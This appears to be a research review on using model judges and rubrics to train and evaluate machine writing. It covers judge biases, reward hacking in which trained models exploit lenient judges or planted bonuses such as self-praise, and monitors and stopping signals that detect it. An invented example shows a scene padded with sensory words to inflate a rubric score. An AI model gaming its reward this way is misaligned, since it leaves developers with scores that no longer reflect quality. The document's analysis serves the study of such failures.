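The same study shows how much revisions could improve with better critiques. On the tasks without checkable answers, revisions averaged 5.16 with no feedback, 5.48 with the models' own feedback, and 7.12 with the human-corrected critiques. The models could evidently make much better revisions but lacked good critiques.

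Researchers have tried to make judgments of fiction more reliable by dividing quality into criteria. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which adapts a well-known test of creative thinking to finished stories. Creative writing experts helped develop its 14 yes-or-no questions, which cover qualities such as pacing, the ending and originality. The study found that the language models of the time could not assess creativity as experts did.

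In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) turned the 14 questions into ratings from 1 to 10 and had models review 263,911 stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. They started with three reviewers but dropped one that had given the top score 93% of the time. The other two agreed poorly. The reliability of their average score was 0.21, which by the Spearman–Brown formula corresponds to an agreement of about 0.11 between individual reviewers. The two reviewers may have disagreed partly because one was more generous.

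Another model merged each pair of reviews into one, and Liu and colleagues had a judge model check 700 of the merged reviews against the stories. The judge rated 97.6% as specific to the story but only 72.9% as faithful, meaning that they made no claims the story contradicts or doesn't support. The separate reviews were faithful more often, at 91.2% and 82.8%, so merging them introduced errors. A review can evidently discuss particular scenes and characters and still be wrong about them, and a reward for specificity alone would not discourage such errors.

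Liu and colleagues used the merged reviews to train smaller models as critics. When the training data contained only the final reviews, almost all the outputs were complete. When it also contained the original reviewers' reasoning, 9% to 14% of the outputs never reached the end, usually because the model started repeating itself. In one output, the model wrote variations of the same remark about the passage of time 688 times. Liu and colleagues measured success by how closely the trained models reproduced the merged reviews, but no human checked those reviews. A critic that reproduced them perfectly would also repeat their claims about events that never happen in the stories.

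## Whether model judges can replace a checkable standard

When a task has no verifier, developers usually rely on a model judge. How well this works depends on how often the judge agrees with readers, and on which readers the developers have in mind. Researchers test judges on pairs of texts that people have compared. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the text people preferred, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

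### Forum voters and professional writers

Fein and colleagues used the Reddit stories in LitBench to test how well ten general-purpose models judge fiction without special training. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a small Llama model to 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers tried several prompts, some of which asked for a prediction of upvotes, and kept the best one for each family of models. Their own reward models, trained on the forum's votes, reached 78% despite being much smaller. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

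Upvotes are good evidence of what a large, casual audience enjoys but much weaker evidence of literary quality. An upvote shows that somebody enjoyed a story, but not that they read the competing story and liked it less. Fein and colleagues note that humor, the time of posting and an author's reputation also affect votes. In their data, stories with witty or darkly comic dialogue tended to win, and stories that explained an invented world at length tended to lose.

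Judges trained on one group of readers' preferences can fail to predict another's. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled 4,729 comparisons from five collections, four based on expert judgments and one on crowd votes. They trained a reward model on 1,000 model-written paragraphs and experienced writers' edited versions of them. The table shows the percentage accuracy on each collection for this model, three untrained OpenAI models, the LitBench reward model and Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text.

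| Judge | Human vs model passages | Long stories by people and models | Model drafts and expert edits | Famous author vs student imitation | Crowd votes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| LitBench reward model | 50.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 66.8 | 53.8 | 53.1 |
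| Pangram | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| Reward model trained on expert edits | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |

The LitBench model did much better than chance only when people had written both texts, as in its training data. The model trained on expert edits did no better than chance on the crowd votes.

One easy collection also raises its 74.3% average considerably. Pangram only estimates whether a machine wrote a text, yet it averaged higher than any untrained judge. A judge can therefore score well on such a benchmark by recognising machine prose, even if it can't tell a good human passage from a mediocre one. Training on expert edits gave no advantage over o1 or o3 in comparing famous authors with students who imitated them. It did help in judging expert edits, where all three untrained judges did worse than chance.

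### Taking away the signs of correctness

A judge may agree with readers mainly because it notices grammatical mistakes and ignored instructions. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of model-written texts in English and Chinese. They discarded texts that had serious grammatical errors, contradicted facts or departed from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

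Reward models that output only a number averaged 52.7%, and 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9%. Reward models that reason in writing before giving a verdict averaged about 65%, with individual results from 50.3% to 81.8%. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% for the whole group, but that is one model's score on the English texts. Another model of the same size and type scored 56.8% on those texts. Written reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. It lowered accuracy on LitBench, and reasoning models had no advantage among the 14 untrained judges.

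Some of the data may be unreliable. Two different reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Ying and colleagues emphasize large swings between genres, but the accuracies for Chinese poetry are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only about 11 pairs. They also describe the pairs as matched for length, although the preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

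The averages combine good and bad judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7% on the English texts and 62.7% on the Chinese ones, well above chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, and guessing would produce a result that low less than once in 10,000 attempts. This suggests that o3 had a consistent preference that the annotators didn't share.

### Expert originals and model replacements

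In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on academic writing. They took published papers, removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Each judge saw the original and the replacement in both orders, reasoned step by step and chose the better one. The judges preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

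A standard rubric made the result more extreme. The researchers had GPT-5.6 write instructions for producing a rubric for each missing section. When the judges scored the sections with these rubrics, the model's version won every time.

Li and colleagues treat these results as errors because they assume the expert originals were better. The papers were selected for quality, but nobody asked human readers to compare the originals with the replacements. A published introduction can be clumsy, and a strong model might sometimes improve on it.

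In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did ask human readers, though about a different kind of text. They had 105 researchers with experience of writing papers on AI compare anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. The researchers made about 3,000 judgments, each covering overall usefulness and four specific qualities. When they compared a human draft with a model's, they preferred the model's only 23% of the time, excluding ties.

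Zhao and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

For overall usefulness, the experts' choices gave human drafts a rating of 1669 and GPT-5.2, the best model, a rating of 1449, which implies that a human draft would beat one from GPT-5.2 78% of the time. An untrained judge, Qwen3-235B, gave human drafts a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2490. Taken literally, that gap implies that the judge would choose the human draft about once in 280,000 comparisons.

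Differences in taste among experts can't account for this. On overall usefulness, pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time, while the judge agreed with the experts 61% of the time. Counting ties as half right, whatever the judge chose, lowered the second figure somewhat.

### Tuning rubrics on expert writing

Li and colleagues tried to correct their judges without collecting new human ratings. They reasoned that published expert writing already shows what good work looks like, so a rubric that scores it below a model's imitation must be faulty. Their method improves the instructions that a model follows when it writes rubrics:

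1. A model follows the current instructions to write a rubric for each missing section.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the expert's section and a model's replacement.
3. Another model sees the average difference between the scores and the cases where the expert lost, then revises the instructions.

In the prompt for the last step, the model is told to make revisions that widen the gap because of real quality, not superficial signs of human authorship. A length limit keeps the model from adding more and more criteria.

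The experiment on academic papers used 52 sections, with some papers held out to test the revised rubrics. Under the initial rubrics, the experts' sections in the held-out papers averaged 3.4 and the model's averaged 7.6. After seven rounds of revision, the averages were 5.0 for the experts and 2.7 for the model. About three-quarters of the change in the gap came from the drop in the model's scores.

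The initial rubrics mostly listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. The model scored well by summarizing the whole paper in each section, while human authors lost points for details they had deliberately left out. The revised rubrics rewarded restraint, a careful choice of details and attention to the section's specific purpose.

The method's obvious weakness is that it rewards any criterion that separates human from machine writing, even one unrelated to quality. Pangram's scores show how well such a criterion can separate the two. In one check, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with human writers whose papers had high, medium or low writing quality. The writers' average leads over the model were 1.39, 0.95 and 0.37 points, respectively. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, the three leads should have been similar, so the rubrics apparently measured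 some quality too.

The results also depended on which judge applied the rubric. Rubrics tuned with one strong judge still favored the experts when another strong judge applied them. But when the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B applied tuned rubrics to stories and Wikipedia articles, it still scored the model above the human authors.

Zhao and colleagues found that examples can also help a judge. They showed Qwen3-235B research suggestions from human drafts, along with earlier expert comparisons chosen for their similarity to the drafts under review. The correlation between the judge's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Randomly chosen examples helped less.

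### What training on the tuned rubrics produced

Li and colleagues then used the rubrics as a reward to train Qwen3.5-27B by reinforcement learning. For academic papers, they tuned the rubrics again after each round of training to target the weaknesses that remained. They trained the model on the first two sets of rubrics and kept the third for testing. The scores below come from GPT-5.6, which was not a judge in training, and are scaled so that the human originals score 10.

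| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The small model improved by 1.2 points on the rubrics it hadn't trained on, a large gain for its size, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. But on the second set of rubrics, eight of the ten models in the study scored above the human authors. The researchers had tuned this set to expose the faults of one partly trained model, and high scores on it evidently did not indicate expert writing in general.

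For fiction, the model continued stories from public-domain books in the author's style. After one round of training, its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model scored 6.8. This test was easier because it used the same rubrics as the training. On Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge they used in training.

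The story scores also did not reflect large changes in style that readers may well notice. Training raised the model's average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. Its paragraphs became fewer and longer. When the researchers added a reward, calculated by a program, for matching the authors' habits, the average sentence length fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

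The human evaluation consisted of 38 comparisons. The researchers read sections for their own papers without knowing which model wrote which version, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2. For stories the result was 19 to 1. Even with so few comparisons, these margins are too wide to attribute to chance. But the readers had designed the method and knew what kind of writing it rewarded, so the results show only that the model improved in their judgment. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, which leaves open how it compares with expert authors or stronger models. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the co-author Jason Weston claimed when announcing the work that they had solved the problem of "AI slop", a common name for poor machine-written text, but the evidence is much too weak to support that claim.

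### Where the errors come from

Fluency is easy to recognise and often accompanies quality, so a judge can rely on it too much. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service answer that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30. A judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" might give it a high score because it is polished. Broad coverage can mislead a judge of academic writing in the same way, as it did with Li and colleagues' initial rubrics.

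Length can also bias model judges. Without a word limit, the models in the study by Li and colleagues wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, and the extra length tended to raise their scores. Length can't be the main reason the judges preferred model-written sections, though, because the main comparisons controlled for it. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model strongly favored the longer story until they balanced the lengths in its training data.

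Developers can remove some misleading criteria by testing them against human choices. Roy and colleagues start with criteria that often give two answers different scores, then keep only those on which the human-preferred answer usually scores higher. For instance, many pairs of answers may differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. This selection raised their judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

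Model judges may also favor writing that resembles their own. Chakrabarty and colleagues give an example in which a language model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with one it had written. The model preferred its own scene for its emotional depth and smoother flow, and found Ernaux's descriptions too literal.

A model judge might favor its own writing or any machine-written prose. The ratings in LitReview Arena suggest the second. Qwen3-235B was both the judge and one of the competing writers. It ranked its own reviews fifth among the nine AI systems, while the experts ranked them sixth, so it showed little favoritism towards itself. Yet it placed human drafts below seven of the nine systems. This may be because language models learn to assign high probability to conventional phrasing, and a judge built from such a model may overrate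 predictable writing. A direct test would compare the judge's ratings of texts that are equal in quality but differ in the probability it assigns them.

Zhao and colleagues found that two model judges from different companies agreed with each other on about 75% of comparisons, more often than Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts. On the quality of research suggestions, the two models also agreed with each other more often than the experts agreed with each other. They interpret this as a shared bias towards polished prose. If they are right, adding more judges won't correct the bias.

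The wording of a rubric can also predict a judge's scores. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a program to guess whether a judge would pass an answer, given the criterion but not the answer. Doctors had written the criteria for medical conversations. The program's accuracy, averaged over passes and fails, was between 80% and 88%. Criteria that the judge tended to mark as failed were longer and more often contained words such as "not".

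This isn't necessarily a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested whether the judge's verdicts depended on the answers. They generated one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it, and had the judge assess each separately. In 38% of 493 pairs, the judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one. In 18% it did the opposite, and in the rest it gave both the same verdict. Coin flips would have produced 25%, 25% and 50%. The judge was a small Qwen model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably do better.

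They also reversed the meaning of criteria and kept the answers the same. The judge changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. This result is harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose recommends neither a low dose nor a high one.

In training, a strict criterion does little harm by itself, because its severity cancels out when the judge scores several answers to the same prompt against the same rubric. A judge that gives good and bad answers the same verdict is a bigger problem, because the actor then has nothing to learn from.

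### When beating chance is enough

Supporters of model judges can reply that a judge only has to beat chance, because random mistakes cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose readers prefer stories with concrete details to stories without them, and a judge picks the preferred kind 55% of the time. A single verdict is barely more reliable than a coin flip. But if the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a more than 99.9% chance that it will pick the preferred kind in a majority of 1,000 comparisons. Training would then slowly move the actor toward writing stories with concrete details.

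The reply fails if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. A judge might pick the better of two drafts 80% of the time when both are plain or both are ornate, but pick the ornate draft 90% of the time when one is plain and one is ornate, whichever is better. If readers prefer the plain draft in 70% of these mixed pairs, the judge is right in only 34% of them. If 30% of all pairs are mixed, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 34%, or about 66%. That is better than most of the untrained judges in the study by Ying and colleagues, but training on its verdicts would make the actor's prose more ornate and less popular with readers, and adding more comparisons would only make this outcome more certain.

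So overall accuracy can't show whether a judge is safe to train on. A result far below chance is a clearer warning. When GPT-4o chose between human and model passages, it was right 7.5% of the time, so reversing its verdicts would have given the right answer 92.5% of the time. It could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart but usually preferred the wrong one.

Other results look more like random error. Chakrabarty and colleagues had nine professional writers rank drafts and edited versions that their reward model had scored. A writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Mistakes in close cases do little harm, because the texts are about equally good. The selection formula from earlier assumes errors of this kind.

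A bias against human writing may matter less in training than in comparisons between people and machines, because in training the judge usually compares one model's outputs with one another. Qwen3-235B was useless for comparing people with models in LitReview Arena, but with the human drafts left out, it ranked the nine AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, with only two pairs of neighbors swapped. Whether a judge that prefers machine prose to expert writing will teach a model to produce more of it, as Li and colleagues warn, depends on whether the features the judge overrates also vary among the actor's own drafts.

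Drafts of the same piece often differ in qualities that a model judge may overrate. One draft of an introduction may cover more of the paper than another, and one story may be longer or more conventional. The systems in LitReview Arena were easier to rank than drafts by a single model because they differed widely in quality and each rating pooled many comparisons. A judge whose errors are mostly harmless at the start of training may also become less reliable as the actor learns to produce what the judge overrates.

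Developers can test for a suspected bias before they start training. For the judge that favors ornate prose, they could collect 50 pairs of the actor's drafts, each with one plain and one ornate version, and ask experienced readers which draft is better. A judge with a true accuracy of 34% on such pairs would have only about a 1% chance of agreeing with the readers on at least half of them. A random sample of 50 pairs would contain only about 15 pairs of this kind, too few to reveal the problem reliably, so the developers would have to suspect the bias toward ornate prose beforehand.

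## How writing gets worse when a model is trained against a judge

People who say that training against a judge makes a model's writing worse may mean any of four things:

- The writing improves, but by less than mathematics or code would with similar effort.
- The proxy score rises while readers' opinion of the writing falls, which is reward hacking.
- Each text may be fine by itself, but the model's texts become more and more alike.
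- Developers concentrate on checkable tasks, and writing stagnates or slips as a side effect.

These problems can occur separately and need different remedies. For example, more training on stories might make up for neglect but could make reward hacking worse.

### Smaller gains

TechCrunch's *The Reinforcement Gap* argues that bug-fixing and competition mathematics improve quickly because developers can repeat automatic tests billions of times, while skills such as writing emails improve far more slowly. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because accuracy in mathematics and a judge's ratings of stories have no common unit.

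One reason to expect smaller gains is that judges of writing give a weaker signal. According to *Beyond Correctness*, reward models reach 95% accuracy on the objective tasks in the RewardBench benchmark, but those that output only a score averaged 52.7% on creative writing. Under the normality assumptions used earlier, these accuracies correspond to a ρ of about 0.99 and 0.08. Choosing the best of 16 drafts would then gain 1.75σ on the objective tasks and 0.15σ on creative writing. This contrast is exaggerated because the creative writing test left out pairs with obvious errors.

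Training on writing may also have to stop sooner than training on mathematics. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can train for much longer with verifiable rewards than with reward models, which are prone to reward hacking. If training improves stories for only a few hundred steps but mathematics for thousands, the total gain on stories could be smaller even if each step helps as much.

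### Higher scores for worse stories

Baldo and colleagues also tested what happens when training on fiction continues for too long. They trained a Qwen model for 200 steps to write short stories for the 12,414 prompts in LitBench's training set, using a reward model based on the forum's votes. They measured quality separately with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark on which a language model grades stories. The reward kept rising, while the benchmark score reached 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

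They then repeated the training with a second language model that looked for bad habits. Every five steps, it read 32 of the stories and could write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge checked each new story against the current penalties and subtracted 0.5 from its reward for each penalty that applied. The benchmark score now peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, even though the reward model gave these stories lower scores.

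Correcting the reward model itself was less successful. Baldo and colleagues tried this on a different task, writing replies to patients in counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies illustrating the known bad habits to the reward model's training data. The actor learned new habits that exploited the reward model, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a judge can do better on a test and still be worse for training. They trained a large model on LitBench's votes to serve as the standard of quality, then trained smaller judges to reproduce its choices. Some judges reasoned before choosing, while others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges matched the large model's choices more often at every size. But in seven of eight comparisons, story-writing models trained with a reasoning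 judge reached a lower peak rating from the large model than those trained with a verdict-only judge.

In one of these runs, the actor's Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By the Elo formula, its final version would lose about 85% of comparisons with its best one. Another copy of the actor, trained with an untrained judge of the same size, had reached 542 by that point, even though training had raised the first judge's accuracy from about 60% to 83%.

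A likely explanation is that the accuracy test used stories by people, whereas the judge had to compare stories by an actor whose style was changing. Judges can rate unusual texts strangely. The German researcher Christoph Heilig gave OpenAI's models increasingly far-fetched versions of a plain passage about a man walking in the rain. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave high ratings to near-nonsense, including the phrase "Photons whispering prayers". A test on ordinary stories would probably miss this weakness, but training might well lead an actor to exploit it.

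No people read the stories in either training experiment, so there is only indirect evidence that readers would have liked the later stories less. The disadvantage of reasoning judges is also uncertain. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the two sets of stories, the stories produced by training with verdict-only judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Training on fiction also does not always lead to a decline this early, since the model that Motwani and colleagues trained was still improving after 1,000 steps.

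### Exploiting the judge or the rubric

A model can still hack its reward when it is trained against a rubric, even though a rubric replaces a general impression with specific criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The model may exploit a judge that misapplies the criteria, or it may meet the criteria and get worse in ways they don't cover.

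Here is an invented example. A user asks for a short scene in which a widower comes home from the funeral. The rubric gives two points each for a detail of sight, sound, smell and touch, and one point each for following the request and for correct grammar. It doesn't mention restraint. The actor first writes:

> He hung up his coat. There were still two cups on the draining board. He dried them both.

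This earns 4 points out of 10, because the cups are its only sensory detail. The actor can try to raise the score with one vague sentence:

> He hung up his coat. The kitchen was full of the sounds and smells of their years together. There were still two cups on the draining board. He dried them both.

A careful judge would still give 4 points, since the scene contains no particular sound or smell. A careless judge might notice the two words and give 8. Developers can solve this problem with a better judge, but that would not help with the next version:

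> He hung up his damp wool coat. Rain ticked at the window like cold fingers. A sharp tang of lemon soap rose from the sink, where grey light trembled on two cups. He dried them both, and the towel was as rough as grief.

A judge that applies the rubric perfectly has to give this scene 10 points, although many readers would prefer the first one. If the rubric added a criterion for restraint that the plain scene met and the ornate one didn't, the criterion would have to be worth more than 6 points for the plain scene to win.

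### How a model won by the rubric and lost overall

Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems on medical and scientific questions rather than stories. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a separate rubric for each question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. They call this judge a verifier, although it is a language model and can be wrong. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. Other runs used gpt-oss-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of each. The panel was not used in training.

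The *exploitation rate* measures how far the model was exploiting the judge. It is based on the criteria that the judge newly marked as met between versions of the model 25 steps apart, and it gives the share of these, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

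Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer had only implied, and accepted a mention of a related topic in place of a specific claim. The sentence about sounds and smells would be an example of the last mistake.

Training with the weaker judge raised the model's scores on written criteria. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 25% to 38% at step 250, then slipped to 36%. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, the model's score rose from 21% to 29%, then fell to 28%. By these measures, the model lost only part of its improvement by exploiting the judge. But in comparisons without a rubric, its answers scored 2.26 points lower overall than the original model's on a scale from 1 to 7.

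The better judge reduced this decline to about one point but didn't prevent it, which points to gaps in the rubrics themselves. After the medical training with gpt-oss-120B, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When they compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

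| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6%. Training raised the model's score on inclusion from 27.6% to 42.5% and lowered its score on avoiding faults from 51.6% to 49.6%. That decline lowered its total score by only about 0.2 points. The model's answers also nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

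The comparison without a rubric wasn't entirely neutral. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favors the original model. No doctors compared the two models' answers.

The size of the effect could be quite different for stories. But the imbalance in the rubrics seems likely to carry over, because it is easier to list what a story should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

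### Detecting and slowing reward hacking

Developers can reduce errors in applying a rubric by giving the judge fewer criteria to check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images by having a program check every criterion it can, such as whether an answer gives the right time. This reduced undeserved credit. In poetry, a program could count the lines in a sonnet but could not check for restraint.

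Developers also need to know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no stronger judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in its input, and researchers calculate how probable these answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

Both log-probabilities are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, and approaches zero as the model learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. However, the gap would not reveal that the rubric is missing a criterion, because a model could learn to follow the rubric exactly and still fill every scene with smells.

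Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL, in which researchers know what the model is exploiting because they planted it. The reward is

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer has a planted feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. A small Qwen model was trained on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, with four planted features for each. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478.

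The model tended to start exploiting a feature sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. Early in training, the odds of self-praise in a good answer were about half those in a poor one, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it. Blessings were about equally common in good and poor health answers, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. If the same holds for fiction, sensory detail could be one of the first things a model overdoes, because good stories often contain it. But six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

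CHERRL also includes an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It compares early and late answers without being told which feature the researchers planted. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were at most six steps outside the range the researchers had calculated. Simpler monitors, which read the model's reasoning one step at a time, missed three of the six. Since all six runs contained hacking, the test didn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Self-praise is also much easier to notice than a gradual loss of restraint.

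A second model judge may not detect the problem either. The model scored 23.7% on a test of following instructions after training on instructions with a bonus for self-praise, compared with 33.3% after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without it.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would earn points every time. The judge marked all answers to the same question on the same criteria, which kept the comparison fair. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, also marked the trained models' answers on two separate benchmarks.

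Without dropout, the largest model's score from the training judge on the medical benchmark rose to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then declined. The gap between the two judges widened from 29 points to 44. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, in percent:

| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Peak without dropout | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Steps 400–600 without dropout | 28.2 | 50.4 |
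| Steps 400–600, dropping about half the criteria | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout therefore recovered almost two-thirds of the loss on medical questions and about two-fifths on scientific ones. Leaving out 60% of the criteria, which Yang and colleagues tried only on medical questions, did slightly worse than leaving out none. Stopping training at the peak would have been better than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs at least 20 times as much for the same amount of text.

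Overlapping criteria make dropout less effective. If the rubric for the widower's scene left out each criterion with probability one half, the criteria for sound, smell and touch would all be absent only one time in eight. Piling on sensory detail would still raise the score the other seven times. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together, but dropout cannot add a criterion for restraint that the rubric lacks. Their stronger judge also graded answers against written criteria, so its scores don't establish that the answers were better overall.

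### Stories that grow alike

A judge that reads one or two stories at a time cannot detect that the model writes much the same story for other prompts. One story about a galactic empire may be excellent, but it is a problem if every prompt produces one. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the actor's stories had the same opening line, even though they came from the version of the actor that the large model had rated highest in that run.

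Reinforcement learning can produce this result even if the judge has only a slight preference. When developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal outcome of training is

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model sets half its stories in lighthouses and half in kitchens, readers like both equally, and the judge scores every lighthouse story 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the ratio becomes e², or about 7 to 1, so 88% of the stories would take place in lighthouses. With β = 0.02, kitchens would almost disappear, at about one story in 22,000.

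Answers to medical and scientific questions can also become more uniform. Late in the science training without dropout, answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues also measured *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Entropy averaged 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with dropout and 0.356 when they dropped similar criteria together.

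Repetition across texts bothers readers, and a score for a single text may not capture this. In *A New Kind Of Creative Poverty*, Wang (2026) reports that almost every writer she knows is repelled by words such as "tapestry" and "delve", which they associate with AI. Neither word is a fault in itself. Wang's report is based on her impression of people she knows, not on a survey.

Different companies' models may also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models respond to open-ended requests so similarly that they threaten human creativity in the long term. It reports that responses to its main example, "Write a metaphor involving time", fall into two clusters.

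Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They grouped the responses in several ways, including by what each one compares time to, and none of the results supported the description of two clusters. They also object that the original study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, because two metaphors about time will naturally have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. Much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some similarity remained after accounting for this. Changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. The dispute is about how similar the models' responses are, so it doesn't settle how much training against judges contributes to that similarity.

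### Neglect

The best evidence that a laboratory has neglected writing is an admission by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, he responded to complaints that GPT-5.2 was harder to read than the older GPT-4.5. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said "I think we just screwed that up" and explained that most of the effort had gone into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a deliberate decision about priorities. Those priorities fit the strong results in professional tasks, coding and mathematics that Fortune (2025) reported when the model launched a month earlier.

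Altman was in a position to know the company's priorities, so his statement is good evidence of them. It is weaker evidence about the writing, because the complaints came from users who knew which model they were using. It also concerns only one model, from 2025.

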